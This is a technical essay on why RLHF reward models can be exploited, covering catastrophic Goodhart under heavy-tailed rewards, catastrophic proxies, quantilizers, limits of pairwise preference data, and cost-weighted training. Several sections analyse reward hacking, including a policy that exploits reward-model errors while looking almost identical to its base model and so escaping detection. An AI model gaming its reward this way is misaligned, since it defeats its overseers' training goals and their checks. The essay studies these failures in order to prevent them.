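### Why a KL penalty can fail

Zhu and colleagues regard the usual KL penalty as a rough form of pessimism because it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail completely. They call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

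Their central theorem concerns the distribution of rewards under the starting model. If that distribution is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, another distribution exists with a mean as high as you like and a KL divergence from the first as small as you like. To construct it, choose a very high reward t and raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, shrinking everything else slightly to make room. A share c/t of responses now earns more than t, so the mean rises by roughly c or more. The KL cost is about

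(c/t) × log(1/Pr(reward > t))

where Pr is the starting probability. For a heavy-tailed distribution the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls to zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the cost stays where it is.

Suppose a policy moves probability 0.0001 onto responses with a reward of 1,000,000. Its mean reward rises by 100. If the reward under the starting policy has a power-law tail, with Pr(reward > x) = x^(−2), these responses started with probability 10^(−12), and the KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.0001 × log(10^8), or about 0.002 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the tail is e^(−x), they started with probability e^(−1,000,000), and the KL divergence is about 100 nats.

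| Reward of the rare responses | New probability | Rise in mean reward | Cost, power-law tail | Cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.002 nats | 100 nats |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 100 | 0.000003 nats | 100 nats |

In the power-law case, β would have to exceed 50,000 for the penalty in the first row to outweigh the gain, and the same gain incurs an even smaller penalty further into the tail. The standard formula for the best policy also fails, because the sum Z(x) is infinite.

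Kwa and colleagues extend the result from distributions of rewards to language models, which can produce any such shift by adjusting their token probabilities. They then model the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. If V is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence keeps the mean of V close to its starting level, so the policy gets an enormous reward without becoming much more useful.

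"Catastrophic" here means that training achieves nothing, which is much milder than irreversible harm. But the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity. If the harm done by the starting model's responses is heavy-tailed, some policy within 0.002 nats of that model does vastly more harm on average, so a small KL divergence does not prove that a policy is safe. Training does not particularly favour that harmful policy unless the reward model overrates the harmful responses.

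Such a policy would also be hard to detect, because in the first row of the table it behaves almost exactly like the starting model 99.99% of the time.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues are cautious about whether training would find them. With an ordinary KL penalty, they think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, perhaps along with the true value. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed level. Once the policy has found a way to exploit the reward model, making the exploit more extreme adds little KL divergence, and a drop in the quality of the policy's ordinary responses can offset that increase.

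Capping the reward would prevent this failure, but it would also hide real stakes. An agent that trades shares, for example, would get the same reward whether it lost a lot or everything.

### Light tails and dependent errors

The results are more encouraging for light-tailed rewards. A limit on KL divergence then also limits how far the mean reward can rise. If the true value V and the error X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then gradually weakening the KL penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit, even though some of the optimisation is wasted on error.

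Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. In their example, the true value V follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a variance of 4. The errors are light-tailed and average to zero at every level of V. Yet the responses with extremely high learned reward come almost entirely from the range between −1 and 1, because only responses in that range have large errors. Their true value therefore stays at about 1 or below, however high the learned reward.

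Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why true performance fell under heavy optimisation in earlier experiments, even though reward models appear light-tailed. If so, a developer who confirms that the tails are light has ruled out the failure caused by heavy tails, but not the more common one caused by dependence.

### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues' random samples were mostly consistent with light tails, but provided little evidence about responses with a probability of 10^(−12). They therefore also searched directly for strings that the Starling reward model scores highly. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama chat model. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from that model and raise mean reward by only 0.026, the opposite of the power-law example. The search covered a minute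 part of more than 10^2000 possible strings, so it doesn't rule out a better exploit.

Later work is more a reason to measure tails carefully than to change that conclusion. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) estimated a tail index for the toxicity scores of four language models' output. The index is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavy one. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. All four models also appeared heavy-tailed when Zhou used the toxicity classifier's probabilities, with indices from 0.9 to 1.2. When Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the indices were between about −0.2 and 0.

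Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable across thresholds for where the tail begins. His data are about toxicity, so they are not evidence either way about reward models. But they show that tail estimates can depend on the scale, and for catastrophic Goodhart the relevant scale is the one on which the policy receives its reward.

Hsu and colleagues estimated the tail of a reward model's scores separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found that the tails varied widely. But their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and by a "heavy tail" they mean that many responses score close to 1, so their results don't show whether a few responses get extremely high scores. Measuring the error itself would be harder still, because it requires knowing the true value of the extreme responses.

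### Proxies that are right almost everywhere

Catastrophic Goodhart requires extreme rewards, but *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that disaster is possible without them if optimisation is strong enough. In the paper's model, humans assign a value between 0 and 1 to every state of the world. Training gives an agent its own value function, the proxy, and guarantees only that the two functions rarely disagree. The agent then optimises the world for the proxy with increasing power. The paper calls a proxy catastrophic if this always drives the expected human value to its minimum.

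When a world has finitely many states and none is perfect, a single error in the learned reward can make an optimised policy choose the worst one. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. Humans give the four possible settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last of these makes two trains collide. A proxy that agrees on the first three settings but gives the collision a value of 1 is wrong about only one state in four, yet an agent that maximises it chooses the collision. The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of switches, so in a larger junction one wrong setting would be a tiny fraction of the total and the agent would still choose it.

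The theorem is stronger for continuous worlds. Suppose training gives a PAC guarantee that human and proxy values differ by more than α with probability below β (here an error rate, not the KL coefficient). For every α and β above zero, there is a catastrophic proxy that satisfies this guarantee. The proof adds a spike to the human value function at the worst state, tall enough to be the maximum and thin enough to satisfy the guarantee, which limits how often large errors occur but not their size.

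Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that increase with every attribute humans value but trade the attributes off differently from humans. Including every attribute does not help much in this case. A restaurant agent rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may end up serving as many meals as possible to miserable customers.

Kwa and colleagues' theorem that light-tailed errors let true value grow without limit assumes that error is independent of value. The spike violates that assumption by putting the largest possible error on the worst possible state, so these results don't contradict the theorem.

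Cross and colleagues concede that they show only that catastrophic proxies exist. They don't estimate how likely training is to produce one, and they describe the proxy in their proof as "not particularly natural". Estimating that probability would require a distribution over the value functions that training produces. They consider one that favours simple functions, but the results depend heavily on the language used to define simplicity. The theorem therefore shows that low average error alone can't prove safety, but it is weak evidence that a real reward model contains such a spike.

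The theorem also describes what happens as optimisation increases without limit. One of the paper's optimisers multiplies each state's probability by e^(k × proxy value) and rescales, which is the RLHF formula with k = 1/β, where β is the KL coefficient. Because proxy values lie between 0 and 1, no state's probability can rise by more than a factor of e^k. A spike with a starting probability of 10^(−12) therefore stays below 1 in 10 million at k = 10, and k has to reach about 27 before the spike could make up half of all outcomes.

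### Limiting how much any response can gain

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. In the power-law example it let the probability of some responses rise a hundred-million-fold for 0.002 nats. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace it with Rényi divergence, which gives large ratios more weight. The version of order 2 is

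log of the sum of (new probability)² / (old probability)

In the example this is about 9.2 nats, and it does not shrink in the second row of the table. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the mean reward finite for a family of tails that includes some heavier than exponential, but not power laws. In their experiments, which used artificially heavy-tailed rewards and deliberate attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the learned reward closer to the true one than a KL penalty did.

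Best-of-N can select a response only if it is among the N draws, so the response's probability can rise at most N-fold. The expected harm is therefore at most N times that of the starting model, whatever errors the reward model makes.

Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers, which apply the same idea. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring share of the starting model's responses, such as the top 1%, instead of taking the best one. With a 1% cutoff, no response can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the starting model. If the starting model gives a catastrophic response once in a billion times, the quantilizer gives one at most once in 10 million. This limit holds even if nobody knows which responses are catastrophic, but a system that answered a billion prompts a day could still produce up to 100 of them a day.

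## Can preference data show how much is at stake?

Ranking model A above model B requires knowing that some comparisons matter far more than others, whereas capping how much any response can gain does not. The easiest place to look for that information is the preference data developers already have. Whitfill and Slocum prove that ordinary comparisons do not contain it in general, and they propose collecting a different kind of label.

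### The impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns a developer who wants the best model from some feasible set, such as all models close enough to the starting one, but collects labels only on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only these labels can pick the developer's favourite model for every feasible set and every possible preference over models.

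Suppose two models behave identically except on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer about a drug dose, and model 2 writes the better birthday message. Two developers, Ana and Ben, agree about which response is better on every prompt, but Ana prefers model 1 because she cares more about the dose, and Ben prefers model 2 because he cares more about the message. Their labels are identical, so any algorithm that uses only the labels returns the same model to both, and either Ana or Ben gets the model they like less. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because Ana and Ben would agree on those too.

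Labelers could also compare gambles within a prompt, such as a mediocre answer against a coin flip between a good one and a bad one. Those choices would fix the relative sizes of the reward gaps on that prompt. But multiplying all of the prompt's rewards by 1,000 would leave every choice within it unchanged, so the labels can't show how the stakes on one prompt compare with those on another.

This is a worst-case result. If one model gives better answers on every prompt, comparisons are enough to identify it, and if all prompts matter about equally, counting wins works fairly well. But real training involves trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation comparisons during a DPO run and found that the average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the comparisons ended higher than it started.

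### Does Bradley-Terry supply the missing scale?

RLHF and DPO produce numerical rewards from comparisons using the Bradley-Terry assumption that people choose more consistently when the gap in reward is larger.

Whitfill and Slocum object that how consistently people prefer one response to another can badly misrepresent how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers a response without a glaring spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. If both improvements win nearly 100% of the time, Bradley-Terry treats them as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one judgement of each pair, so they can't show how consistent the preference is.

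The opposite mistake is possible too. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a judge with limited attention:

log-odds of choosing a response = default bias + attention × true gap

With no default bias, a true gap of 10 and attention of 0.01 give log-odds of 0.1, so the judge picks the better response 52.5% of the time. A true gap of 0.1 with attention of 1 gives the same figure. A subtly wrong dose and a trivial difference in wording can therefore look alike in the data. More comparisons of the same kind can't separate them, because many combinations of reward, attention and bias fit the same choice frequencies.

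Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the majority is right about every pair. But the log-odds of preferring B to C are five times as large as those of preferring A to B or A to C. The best-fitting scores are then proportional to 8 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B first because its advantage over C was so easy to see.

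There is some evidence that preference data can show how much is at stake. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested Bradley-Terry models on synthetic data with known utilities and found that the learned gaps correlated with the true ones. This could be because log loss rewards accurate probabilities and a neural network applies what it learns from one comparison to similar ones. However, in two of their three settings, the simulated judges made more mistakes on close pairs, roughly as Bradley-Terry assumes. Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that a dataset that compares poms only with poems and code only with code gives no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code. The same problem applies to comparing answers about drug doses with birthday messages.

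The exact form of the noise matters as well. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a variant of Bradley-Terry in which the probability of choosing a response is its utility divided by the sum of the two utilities. Utilities of 2 and 1 then give a probability of two in three, and so do utilities of 0.002 and 0.001, so the probabilities don't depend on the overall scale of a prompt's utilities. To infer that scale from preferences, a developer would need to know in advance that judges follow the usual exponential rule rather than this one, and Zhao and colleagues consider such assumptions largely unverifiable.

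### How far from the best model?

Failing to find the best model would matter little if comparisons always led to one that was nearly as good. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) raises this possibility. Researchers study it using "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the learned policy's average utility.

The results are mixed at best. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model but that users have different preferences. Under this assumption, the lowest distortion any method can guarantee is about half the parameter that measures how sharply choices respond to utility. The distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with this parameter, or have no limit, depending on how developers sample the comparisons.

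Zhao and colleagues show that training on comparisons can produce a poor model even when people don't disagree. They treat a language model as a fixed set of skills, and training as learning which skill to use on which prompts. The model can't tell all prompts apart. Even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons, for some utilities the trained model is worse than the best available one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of skills. This holds even if the utilities on each prompt add up to 1, so that every prompt has the same total stakes.

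The strategy that loses out is typically a cautious one. With some numbers filled in, their simplest example looks like this:

| Utility of | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Skill B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Skill C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

If the model has to use one skill for all three prompts, C is the best choice. But C isn't the best response to any one prompt, and A beats it on two of the three. Standard RLHF is equivalent to a voting rule that gives a skill one point for each rival it beats on each prompt. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so RLHF picks A, which fails completely on prompt 3.

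Zhao and colleagues found a real bias in the same direction. They generated two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one direct and one that backtracked to check for mistakes. An AI judge (Gemini 2.0 Pro) preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. A judge that looks at one finished answer at a time can see the extra steps that checking adds, but not the errors that checking prevents in other answers.

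### Asking what a better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is cardinal feedback in the form of willingness to pay. Labellers state the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Call this amount w. The reward model then minimises a squared error:

loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

CDPO, a version of DPO, uses the same loss with DPO's expression for the reward gap. Money provides a common scale for weighing improvements, which comparisons lack, since an improvement worth $5 should count as much as five worth $1.

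With accurate labels, this loss ranks model A above model B. Suppose both models predict the size of every gap correctly and err only in its direction. The squared error is then 4 for each misjudged routine pair and 40 billion for each misjudged critical pair. The mean squared error is about 0.08 for A and 2 million for B.

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements from five labellers, on conversations from Chatbot Arena (a site where users compare chatbots) and an Anthropic dataset. The labellers said that adding an amount made each comparison take only about 6–10% longer. On held-out data, CDPO's reward gaps predicted the stated amounts with 56% lower squared error than DPO's, so the amounts contained information that Bradley-Terry had not recovered.

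The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labellers to say which model they preferred overall. Based on labels for the individual prompts, CDPO favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%, with both counted as right if the labeller was indifferent. This is good evidence that people's stated amounts add up to match their overall preferences. It also shows that on ordinary prompts, plain comparisons usually lead to the right model.

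In a simulation where a reward model supplied exact gaps as labels, CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO. The results from training a 7-billion-parameter language model on the human labels were less clear. The table shows how often each method favoured the preferred response on held-out comparisons, first counting every comparison equally and then weighting each by willingness to pay. β is the KL coefficient.

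| β | DPO, equal weights | CDPO, equal weights | DPO, weighted | CDPO, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

Whitfill and Slocum's main result is the middle row, where CDPO does better on the comparisons that matter most and about equally well overall. That fits their explanation that CDPO concentrates on important cases. At β = 0.1 it also did better on substantive differences (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse on stylistic ones (55.6% against 66.7%). But several of these figures are close to the 50% expected from chance, the bottom row is well below it, and they give no error bars. The weighted advantage appears at all three settings, which is encouraging, but its size is very uncertain.

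### From ordinary chat to catastrophes

These tests provide little evidence about rare disasters. If 1 comparison in 10,000 is critical, as in the running example, a random sample of 25,000 comparisons contains 2.5 critical ones on average and has an 8% chance of containing none.

The stated amounts also varied much less than stakes can. One labeller put 6.34 on getting a real answer about data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message, and the paper's example of a low value is 0.13, for a slightly more formal explanation of the nuclear family. These are typical high and low values, not the extremes, and their ratio is about 49 to 1. The running example has a ratio of 100,000 to 1. Overall, the tails of the distribution decayed faster than those of a logistic distribution, which is itself light-tailed. (Whitfill and Slocum count this against Bradley-Terry, but Bradley-Terry describes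 the noise in judging one pair and not how gaps vary between pairs.)

Heavy tails would also distort the method for putting labellers on a common scale, which divides each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. Suppose two labellers each judge 5,000 pairs, and their routine amounts have a standard deviation of about 1. One of them also judges a single critical pair and values it at 100,000. That labeller's standard deviation rises to about 1,400, so after the division, a routine improvement counts about 1/1,400 as much as the same improvement from the other labeller.

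Whitfill and Slocum prove that their method finds the best model, but only if the data cover every prompt and every pair of responses. No real dataset covers nearly that much, and rare prompts are the most likely to be missing. The proof also assumes the value of money is linear, which is reasonable for a few dollars but not for a sum that would bankrupt the labeller. People also can't offer more than they have, however bad the outcome.

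Stated amounts have biases of their own. When payments are imaginary, people tend to name higher figures than they would actually pay. Whitfill and Slocum consider the difference minor, citing a meta-analysis from 2005. The bias does harm if it is larger for some topics than for others, but not if everyone overstates everything by the same factor, because multiplying every reward by a constant doesn't change which model is best. Economists have also long studied preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) assembles 314 experiments from 42 studies of these reversals. When a person's choice and prices conflict in this way, it is unclear which should guide training.

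None of this helps when the labeller doesn't notice the danger. A labeller who overlooks a misplaced decimal point in a dose will offer very little to correct it.

### Comparing stakes without numbers

The theorem covers only comparisons within a prompt, so money isn't the only way around it. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) have a judge look at two comparisons, usually on different prompts, and say which preference is stronger. Training then pushes the reward gap of the stronger preference above that of the weaker one. One such label would be enough to distinguish Ana from Ben.

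Chittepu and colleagues used AI judgements instead of human ones. With 5,000 comparisons and strength labels from GPT-4.1, a separate reward model scored their policy's responses above those of ordinary DPO 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for a version of DPO that used numerical scores as margins. Accuracy on held-out comparisons hardly changed. To keep training stable, they capped the margin that the weaker preference can impose, so beyond the cap their loss no longer forces a critical gap to exceed a routine one.

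Ranking preferences by strength does not show how much stronger one is than another. Such a ranking can establish that a wrong dose is worse than a typo, but not whether it is worse than 1,000 typos. Kaufmann and colleagues note that enough rankings of differences can in theory determine utilities up to a linear transformation. For drug doses and typos, that would require many cases of intermediate severity.

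Choices between gambles can measure the stakes more directly. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) builds on standard expected utility theory, in which a rational person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. If someone is indifferent between a guaranteed typo in one conversation and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a wrong dose in another, then for that person the wrong dose is 100,000 times as bad. The gamble has to span two prompts, for the reason that Ana and Ben illustrate. Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery choices as future work. Measuring extreme stakes this way requires tiny probabilities, which people handle badly.

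Developers can also infer the strength of a preference from data they already have. Kaufmann and colleagues tried this on a dataset with four human judgements per comparison. Using agreement between the judges as a sign of strength raised the reward model's score on a standard benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. The judges' own ratings of a preference as slight or clear added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and response times did poorly. Agreement is useful for learning ordinary preferences, but like choice frequency, it doesn't measure how much is at stake, because judges can all agree about something as minor as a typo.

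### The circularity objection

A more basic objection to all of these methods is that weighting errors by harm seems to presuppose the values that developers are trying to learn. If the harm of an error is the true reward lost by choosing the worse response, then a developer who knew how harmful each error was would already know the true reward gaps and have little left to learn.

I think this is right about exact costs and much weaker against rough ones.

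Stakes are often easier to recognise than right answers. A person who does not know the correct dose of a drug can still tell that a question about doses is more serious than one about birthday messages. A developer can therefore know roughly how harmful an error would be before knowing which response is wrong.

Rough estimates of harm can also be enough to tell which model is safer. In the running example, A is safer than B whenever a critical error does more harm than about 200 routine ones. A developer who guessed 1,000 instead of the true 100,000 would still put B's harm at 59,999 and A's at 19,998. The developer could therefore rank the two models correctly using severity classes that differ by factors of ten or more, even with very imprecise weights.

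Zhao and colleagues offer some theoretical support for coarse labels. They cite a voting-theory result in which a little cardinal information from each voter keeps distortion below a constant, however many skills the model has. The number of cardinal questions per voter grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of skills. Zhao and colleagues suggest that flagging especially poor responses could be one source of this information. However, the voters here are prompts, so each prompt still needs some cardinal labels.

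Sorting errors into severity classes still takes value judgements, because somebody has to decide whether a leaked secret belongs with a lost file or with a lost life. People plausibly agree on a few broad classes more readily than on exact amounts, but neither Zhao and colleagues nor Whitfill and Slocum test this. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small shared set of ordinary comparisons.

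Misclassifying a case is more dangerous than choosing the wrong weight. Suppose reviewers recognise only half of the 100 critical comparisons, and B's 50 critical errors all fall in the half they miss. B's measured harm is then 10,049, and B looks safer than A again. This could easily happen, because labellers probably overlooked the same dangers as reviewers, and a model trained on the labels would tend to get those cases wrong. Classes based only on the prompt have the opposite problem, because they give a critical weight to any two answers about a drug dose, even two correct answers that differ only in politeness.

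### Asking where a wrong answer would matter

A developer can also start with a range of possible values and narrow it where the differences have consequences. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) apply this idea to robots in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*. They represent a user's preferences as weights on features of a route, such as its duration and the areas it crosses. The robot shows the user two routes at a time and learns the weights from the user's choices.

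Let P be the best route under one candidate set of weights and Q the best route under another. The regret of P under Q's weights is

regret = cost of P under Q's weights / cost of Q under Q's weights

Suppose a factory robot can take a short route through a busy area or a long route around it. If the user barely minds the busy area, the short route has a penalty of 10 and the long one 12. If the user minds it a lot, the short route has a penalty of 100 and the long one still 12. Wrongly choosing the long route therefore has a regret of 12/10, or 1.2, and wrongly choosing the short one has a regret of 100/12, or about 8.3. The algorithm adds the two regrets, multiplies the sum by the probability of each candidate given the answers so far, and shows the user the pair of routes with the highest result. Two candidates that lead to the same route have a regret of 1 in each direction, however different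 their weights are, so the algorithm gives that question low priority.

Wilde and colleagues compared the regret method with choosing the questions that reveal most about the weights. In a navigation task with 19 weights, the regret method found the best route in nearly all runs after five questions. After eight questions, the other method's routes were still about 15% worse than the best route on average. In a simple driving task, the two methods did about equally well after ten questions, but the regret questions were easier: simulated users answered 94% of them correctly, compared with 84% for the other method. All the users were simulated, so real people may not find the questions as easy.

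The method reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. The developer has to set limits on each weight in advance, and if the true penalty for crossing an area is far above the limit, no question will reveal it. Because the method multiplies by probability, a disastrous but unlikely candidate may never come up. And because regret is a ratio, a route with a penalty of 2 instead of 1 counts the same as one with a penalty of 200,000 instead of 100,000. That is harmless when the robot has one task, but across many prompts it discards how much is at stake in one prompt relative to another, which comparisons already failed to capture.

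For language models, a developer would need to measure regret as a difference in harm, and rough severity classes could provide the starting range. Suppose the developer is sure only that a critical error is between 50 and 1,000,000 times as harmful as a routine one. To choose between models A and B, the developer can ask labellers whether it is more than about 200 times as harmful, which doesn't require them to put a price on a life.

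## Does weighting each mistake by its cost improve training?

A developer who has even rough costs, such as a few severity classes, can multiply the loss on each comparison by its cost. As a way of scoring finished models, this works. In the running example, if both models separate every pair by a gap of 2, the average cost-weighted log loss is 1.44 for model A and 11.42 for model B, so A comes first. The weighted loss also puts a ceiling on harm. A misordered pair has a gap of zero or less, so its log loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69, and therefore

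expected harm ≤ (average of cost × log loss) / 0.69

Whether developers should train on the weighted loss is much less clear. The main alternative is to train without the costs and apply them only when the model makes a decision.

### Using the costs after training

The classic statement of this alternative is Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Elkan's rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, given the model's probabilities. Suppose a model estimates a probability p that a patient has pneumonia, a missed case costs 99, and a false alarm costs 1. Staying silent then costs 99p on average, and raising the alarm costs 1 − p. The alarm is the cheaper option when

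1 − p ≤ 99p, which means p ≥ 1/100

So the model should raise the alarm at a probability of 1%, even though the patient is probably healthy. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give the general version:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and then applying the rule to the model's probabilities. If the costs change later, only the threshold has to change. The drawback is that the probabilities have to be accurate, including near zero when the costs are extreme. A model that outputs 0.5% for patients whose true risk is 2% will miss all of them. Ling and Sheng describe a variant that only needs to rank patients correctly by risk, because it finds the best threshold by trial and error on the training data.

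The same rule applies to a choice between two answers. Suppose one answer to a question about a drug gives a dose and the other tells the user to ask a pharmacist. If wrongly giving the dose is 99 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, the policy should give the dose only when that answer is at least 99% likely to be the better one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its reward must exceed the other answer's by at least log 99, or about 4.6.

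In the running example, however, misordering a pair does the same harm in either direction, so the two costs in the formula are equal and the threshold is 50% for routine and critical pairs alike. Elkan's rule can't correct model B, which has half of its critical pairs in the wrong order, because B needs to learn to order those pairs correctly and the rule only changes how a model uses what it has already learned.

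### What weights do to the log loss

Label weights and case weights have very different effects. A label weight depends on which answer the judge preferred. For instance, a comparison might count 99 times as much if the judge preferred the cautious answer. A case weight depends only on the comparison itself, so a question about doses gets the same weight whichever answer the judge prefers.

Suppose a share q of judges prefer response 1 to response 2, and the model gives that preference a probability P. With a weight of w₁ on labels that favour response 1 and w₂ on labels that favour response 2, the average loss is

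−w₁ q log P − w₂ (1 − q) log(1 − P)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best P:

P / (1 − P) = (w₁ / w₂) × q / (1 − q)

The reward gap d is the logarithm of the left-hand side, so

d = log( q / (1 − q) ) + log( w₁ / w₂ )

Label weights therefore shift the fitted gap by the logarithm of their ratio. At 99 to 1 the shift is 4.6, which turns a probability of 1% into 50%. This has the same effect on decisions as Elkan's threshold, and a developer could produce the same shift without weights by adding 4.6 to the gap after training.

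With more than two responses, label weights can also be inconsistent. If the ratio is 10 to 1 for both A over B and B over C, the shifts are consistent only if the ratio for A over C is 100 to 1. Otherwise, no single set of scores can match all three weighted preferences.

With case weights, w₁ equals w₂, so the last term is zero and the best gap is the same as without weights, even for a comparison with a weight of 100,000. Weighting by stakes therefore makes no difference when data is unlimited and the model can fit every probability. It matters only when too little data or capacity forces the model to trade accuracy on some comparisons for accuracy on others.

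A crude reward model illustrates the second case. Its only adjustable part is a bonus or penalty for sounding confident, which is the same for every prompt. Judges prefer the confident answer in 80% of the 999,900 routine comparisons and 10% of the 100 critical ones. Without weights, the fitted probability that a judge prefers the confident answer is 79.99%, so the model always ranks that answer first. This ranking contradicts 90 critical labels, and the total harm is about 9.2 million. When each comparison is weighted by the harm a mistake on it would do, the fitted probability falls to 16%, and the model always ranks the cautious answer first. That ranking contradicts 80% of the routine labels but only 10 critical ones, and the total harm falls to about 1.8 million. A model that could distinguish the two kinds of prompt would do 1.2 million in harm with or without weights.

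### What weighting costs in data

Heavy weights make a dataset behave like a much smaller one. A standard measure is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an average with the same sampling error, assuming that the losses vary about as much in every kind of case. In the running example, the weights add up to 10,999,900 and their squares to just over a trillion. Dividing the square of the first sum by the second gives an effective sample size of about 121, so the million comparisons estimate the weighted loss about as precisely as 121 equally weighted ones would.

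Smaller weights lose less data:

| Weight on a critical comparison | Critical share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 |
| 200 | 2% | 208,000 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 12,000 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 400 |
| 100,000 | 91% | 121 |

A weight of 1,000 is still large enough to rank model A above model B, and it leaves about a hundred times as much effective data as weighting by the actual stakes does. This is a reason to cap the weights well below those stakes. However, a model trained with the cap will accept more critical errors in exchange for routine improvements than the developer would.

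Resampling the data instead of weighting the loss doesn't avoid the problem. One method that Ling and Sheng describe keeps each training example with a probability proportional to its cost. In the running example, it would keep all 100 critical comparisons and about 10 routine ones. The method repeats this sampling, trains a model on each sample and combines the models. Together, the samples include many of the routine comparisons that any single sample discards, but they all contain the same 100 critical ones. Weights can correct for rare examples being a small share of the data, but not for there being too few to learn from, a distinction Ling and Sheng make.

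Collecting more critical comparisons helps. If half of the million comparisons were critical, each critical comparison would need a weight of only 20 and each routine one a weight of 2 to give the same weighted average as before, and the effective sample size would be about 599,000. But half a million critical comparisons are hard to find when they make up 1 in 10,000 of ordinary traffic.

### A test of weighting against adjusting afterwards

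The most direct experiment on this question is in *Misaligned by Design*, by Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025). They trained a neural network to recognise diseases on chest X-rays, using 91,324 images with one label each. They trained one version with label weights that made a pneumonia case count 99 times as much as an image with any other label, and a second version on the ordinary log loss. After training, they multiplied the second version's predicted probabilities by the same weights and rescaled them to add up to one. They then scored both versions on the weighted loss, which only the first had trained on.

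The version trained without weights did better. Its lowest weighted loss averaged 0.749 over five runs, compared with 0.805 for the version trained with weights, and it had the lower loss after every pass through the training data and in every run. Autor and colleagues repeated the test with three other conditions. In a second application, they fine-tuned an image model on CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs, and gave the extra weight to the hardest class, which was cats in the 10-class version and maple trees in the 100-class version.

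| Class with 99 times the weight | Weighted loss, trained with weights | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (dense patches in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

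The weighted and adjusted runs overlapped only for infiltration, where the best weighted run did slightly better than the worst adjusted one. Infiltration is also by far the most common of the four conditions, appearing in about 10% of the training images, compared with 0.3% for pneumonia.

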